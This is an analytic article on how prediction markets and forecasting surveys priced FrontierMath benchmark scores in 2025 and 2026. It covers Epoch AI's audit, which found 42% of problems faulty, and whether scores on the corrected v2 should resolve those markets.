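A user called SG asked traders to predict the top score directly in the Manifold market *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* The rules set no cost limit and allowed systems to run for a week or more, provided that AI experts broadly accepted the result. On 12 July 2025, the market had 44 traders and an expected score of 55.1%. Traders gave a 27% chance to a score below 40%, 56% to 40–74%, 13% to 75–90% and 4% to anything higher.

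The 55.1% suggests more precision than those prices contain. It closely matches the average you get by taking the middle of each range and starting the lowest one at 25%, roughly o3's score:

0.27 × 32.5 + 0.56 × 57 + 0.13 × 82.5 + 0.04 × 95 ≈ 55.2.

Someone who bet on 40–74% because they expected 42% therefore pushed the displayed expectation towards 57%. The displayed expectation was 14 points too high, but the traders' favourite range contained the final 40.7%. By 6 December, after Gemini 3 Pro and five days before GPT-5.2, the expected score on Manifold had fallen to 47.2%. The 68 traders still gave a score of 40% or more a 55% chance, compared with 27% in the AI Digest market in late October.

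### The survey and Metaculus

The survey's median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but the breakdown in Epoch AI's review suggests that luck played a large part. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The AI Futures Project counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. A different mix of the two groups would have moved the overall median away from 40%.

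The respondents were better at judging their own uncertainty. For FrontierMath, 132 of them also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and 76.5% of these ranges did.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall in the survey, submitted forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. In a later review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that these forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Although inclined to expect fast progress, Cotra had not foreseen that the best FrontierMath score would jump from 2% to about 25% within days.

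The same question was open on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading. On 22 February 2025, the median forecast there was 65.7%, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%. The actual result was below that range. Only 15 people had taken part. They could already see OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini, which came out after the survey had closed, and this may be why they expected an even higher score than the survey's later respondents did. A later, undated copy of the page shows an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters.

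Epoch AI's staff made the same mistake. The staff member who wrote its review predicted in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. A quarter of the problems were supposedly at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of the problems at both levels would score close to 75%.

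The author later gave two explanations for the error. One is that the tiers don't separate what AI can solve from what it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. OpenAI's figures support this, since o3-mini did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the easier problems. The other is that the author, like many survey respondents, read too much into o3's sudden jump.

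The shares of easy and hard problems were also out of date. In the February 2025 version, a model that solved every problem in the first two tiers and no others would score 60% instead of 75%, but 60% is still far above the actual result.

The starting point was also misleading, as the author acknowledges. Forecasters saw OpenAI's measurement of about 25% for o3, while AI Digest took the final score of 40.7% from Epoch AI's tests. o3's best score on those tests was 18.7%, so the gain over the year was 22 points, compared with about 16 from OpenAI's figure. Forecasters who relied on the 25% figure were therefore likely to predict too high a score even if they judged the pace of progress correctly.

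## The 80% and 85% questions and the corrected benchmark

At the end of 2025 the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, and several markets on 80% and 85% with later deadlines were still open. By June 2026 two models had scored about 87%, but on a corrected version of the benchmark, for which Epoch AI had repaired or removed 42% of the problems. Most of the markets had no clear rule on how to treat scores from a corrected version.

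### Prices until spring 2026

Matthew Barnett's Manifold market, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, was the largest of these, with 230 traders by July 2025. Barnett set no limit on computing power, accepted any fully automated method and kept the right to decide which results are valid. His terms include nothing about new versions of the benchmark.

Bayesian ran two similar Manifold markets with deadlines a year earlier: *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* and *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*. Both count only scores on the original benchmark. In February 2026 Bayesian confirmed that this means Tiers 1–3.

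| Date | Over 85% before 2028 | Over 85% before 2027 | Over 80% before 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | 72% | 55% | – |
| 12 July 2025 | 58% | – | – |
| 17 September 2025 | – | 33% | – |
| 29 October 2025 | – | – | 41% |
| 24 November 2025 | – | 34% | – |
| 13 December 2025 | 55% | – | – |
| 24 March 2026 | – | – | 47% |
| 19 April 2026 | – | 35% | 45% |

Manifold's probability that AI would pass 85% before 2027 fell from 55% to 33% between April and September 2025, which fits the slow progress of those months. The flat price afterward is harder to explain. Epoch AI reports that the best score in its own runs rose from under 30% in September to 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, yet by April 2026 the probability had risen only two points. Traders may have thought that the progress only made up for the time that had passed.

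The gap between Bayesian's two markets is also odd. On 19 April 2026, prices of 45% for the 80% threshold and 35% for the 85% threshold implied a 10% chance that the best score would end up between the two, and a 78% chance (0.35 / 0.45) that an AI that passed 80% would also pass 85% by the deadline. The 78% figure is reasonable if scores can climb to 100%, but it fits poorly with an argument in the comments that errors in the benchmark capped scores at about 90%.

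On 12 July 2025, prices in Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 57% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026. By 23 February 2026 this had fallen to about 36%, and 2027 was the most likely year, just ahead of 2026. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* was a smaller market. On 9 May 2026 its 11 traders put 17% on 2026 and 49% on 2027. The 17% is half the price in Bayesian's market three weeks earlier, but with so few traders the difference means little.

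### Why traders bet on NO

One reason was that faulty problems limit the highest possible score. Bayesian cited a reported error rate of 10%, twice what an early trader had assumed, and announced a separate market on solving 85% of the solvable problems. With 10% errors, an AI would need to solve 94% of the sound problems (0.85 / 0.90) to reach the original threshold. Another trader, who knew of no audit of the answers, asked where the 10% came from but got no reply on the page.

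NO bettors also relied on Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, which estimated that less than 70% of the problems were solvable by the models available then. One comment on the 85% market claimed that "current architectures hit a fundamental wall around 70%". A robot symbol next to that trade and similar ones suggests that automated accounts made them. One of their comments, written with ten months to go, correctly gave the best score as about 40%, but another, with nine months to go, gave an outdated figure of 29%.

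Epoch AI had claimed something much narrower. Across 127 runs of various models, at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. Epoch AI then estimated how many more problems the same models would solve if it kept running them. Going from one GPT-5 run to two had added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 had added only 1.5. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, GPT-5 had about one point left. The same method gave six more points for ChatGPT Agent. Epoch AI guessed another six for all the other models and, to be cautious, assumed that none of these gains overlapped:

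57 + 1 + 6 + 6 = 70%.

The 70% was therefore a rough upper limit for the models of October 2025 when given many attempts per problem. Epoch AI did not say that later models, or models with a similar architecture, would stop there. In the same article, it repeated its projection that AI would reach 70% in the first half of 2026 and said its findings made this believable. A trader who accepted that projection would have expected AI to have at least six months to gain the remaining 10 or 15 points.

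To be safe, Epoch AI also assumed that 10% of the problems had errors. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and had estimated 7% when it released the benchmark. The 10% assumption left 20% of the problems as sound but probably too hard for the models of the time.

### The audit

All these error rates were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. All the prices above predate this news.

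After a human review, the final number of faulty problems was higher still, at 147 of 350, or 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes of 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, and it corrected 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removed 7. The new version, v2, has 338 problems.

PLD1, one of the public example problems, shows how an error can lower a model's score. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the problem's statement was wrong. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but did not match the stored answer.

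Model rankings on v2 were similar to the old ones, but all the scores were higher, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that after the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to about 76%.

To estimate how much of this the errors can explain, suppose a model got no credit for faulty problems and solves the repaired ones as often as the sound ones. Of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in v1, between 29 and 31 were sound, depending on whether the two public problems were among those corrected. The AI co-mathematician had solved 23 problems, so it should score between 74% and 79% on v2, which is consistent with its actual score.

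GPT-5.5 had solved 17, which predicts a score of only 55% to 59%, well below 72.5%. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the standard error of such a score is about seven points. The two runs may also have used different settings. The repaired problems may also be easier for models than the rest, because an AI-assisted audit is most likely to find a wrong stored answer when a model can work out the right one.

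### The highest possible score on v1

The same reasoning gives an approximate limit for Tiers 1–3. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound, so a model that solved all of these and got no credit for the others would score 56% to 59%. The true limit was probably somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous problem or make the same mistake as a problem's author.

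A score above 85% was almost certainly out of reach. It would take 247 answers marked correct, at least 75 of which would have to match the stored answers to faulty problems. A score above 80% would take 233, including at least 61 such matches. Traders who assumed that 5% or 10% of the problems had errors considered 85% difficult but possible.

This also changes what the earlier scores mean. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on v1 is about 145 correct answers. If those were all to sound problems, the model had solved 84% to 90% of the sound problems. Traders on Bayesian's markets saw a score of 50%, when the model's score on sound problems alone may have been close to 85%.

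The audit also changes how to read Epoch AI's October analysis. Models had solved 165 problems at least once, which is about the number of sound problems. The two groups differ if models got credit for some faulty problems, but many of the 125 problems that no model had solved were probably faulty rather than too hard. Epoch AI had given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Some of the ten may have had no correct stored answer.

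Epoch AI announced on the day of the release that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of v2 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied, citing the LM Council leaderboard, gives 87.7% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3. Both models narrowly passed 85%. Tiers 1–3 of the new version have 285 private problems, so a score of 87% is about 248 correct answers, and 243 are enough to exceed 85%. The standard error is about two percentage points, or roughly six problems. No later score for Tiers 1–3 is available, but newer models have done much better on Tier 4, so the record has presumably risen.

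### Do scores on v2 count?

No copy of these markets' pages from after the audit is available, so it is unclear whether any has resolved. The 2027 markets have not reached their deadline, and their creator may have left them open.

Under Barnett's terms, v2 should count. The question is whether anyone credibly reports an average accuracy above 85% "on the FrontierMath benchmark", and Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, has reported one under that name. Including or excluding Tier 4 makes no difference, because Claude Fable 5 exceeded 85% on both sets. An objection that the model trained on the test problems is also unlikely, since OpenAI is the only AI company with access to private problems and Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's model. Barnett never limited the market to the original problems, though someone could argue that its description refers to them because it quotes the original paper's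 abstract.

The two markets on which year AI would reach each threshold also have no rule about benchmark versions. If v2 counts, 2026 is the right answer in both. Traders had given 2026 a 35% chance for the 80% threshold in February and a 17% chance for the 85% threshold in May.

Bayesian's markets are harder to decide. The rule about the original benchmark began as a reply to Eric Neyman, who had asked what would happen if Tier 4 became part of the official benchmark. Neyman thought it fair to use the original problems, "modulo small tweaks/corrections". According to Manifold's page, Bayesian answered that only the original benchmark counts. Bayesian did not comment on corrections.

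One argument for counting v2 is that the rule is about added tiers and problems, and v2 adds neither. It has 295 of the original 300 problems, many with corrected statements or answers. Traders could also have expected corrections, because Epoch AI wrote in October 2025 that it would update the benchmark periodically. Another argument is that YES is nearly impossible if only v1 counts. A model could most easily match 75 faulty answers if it had seen the answer key, which Bayesian's terms treat as cheating.

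On the other hand, Neyman wrote about small corrections, but Epoch AI changed or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. People who bought NO because of the errors were betting on the uncorrected benchmark. Bayesian seems to have understood the market the same way, since a separate market on the solvable problems would have had little point if the faulty ones were not going to matter.

The case for counting v2 is somewhat stronger. The rule was written to exclude additions, and under the strict reading, the resolution of a question about AI ability would depend on the quality of the answer key. But a trader who bought NO after reading Bayesian's comment about errors would have a fair complaint.

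### The best Tier 4 score of 2026

AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026 included a question about Tier 4, which Manifold matched with the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. The organisers planned for corrections, so if Epoch AI releases an updated version "with comparable difficulty", the score on that version counts. The rules on cost and pass@k are the same as in the 2025 market, and Eli Lifland again makes the final decision.

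| Best Tier 4 score by 31 December 2026 | 23 February 2026 | 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

Scores were already rising quickly. The record was 19% until January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.4 Pro followed with 38%. One trader called GPT-5.4's results "lowkey insane" and noticed that Bayesian had apparently priced them in. Bayesian replied that this had probably been an overreaction. Between the two dates in the table, the traders' median rose only from about 64% to 68%.

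On v1, that median would have been near or above the highest achievable score, since only 60% to 65% of the private problems were sound. On v2, it was too low from the first day, when Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

Higher scores followed within months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in a run begun on 30 August, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in one begun on 29 September. Both figures come from Epoch AI's downloadable data, as reproduced by the website LLM Reference. No Epoch AI page showing the 100% score is available. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98%, which supports the lower figure.

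A score of 100% also suggests that few serious errors remain in Tier 4, because the model's answers matched every stored answer that Epoch AI checked.

The market's resolution is not available, but "90% or more" looks very likely to win. In the same data, two other models also reached that range: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored exactly 90%, which the top bucket includes. The cost rule should not be an obstacle, because Epoch AI limits token use and each Tier 4 problem represents several weeks of research by a mathematician.

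The AI co-mathematician's score rose by about as much as the errors alone would predict, so the mathematics in v2 is probably not much easier. Whether v2 is of "comparable difficulty" is still arguable, because GPT-5.5's score doubled between the versions and the seven problems Epoch AI removed might have been among the hardest. If Lifland accepts the new version, traders who bought shares in the top bucket at Ṁ0.04 on 9 May will receive 25 times what they paid.
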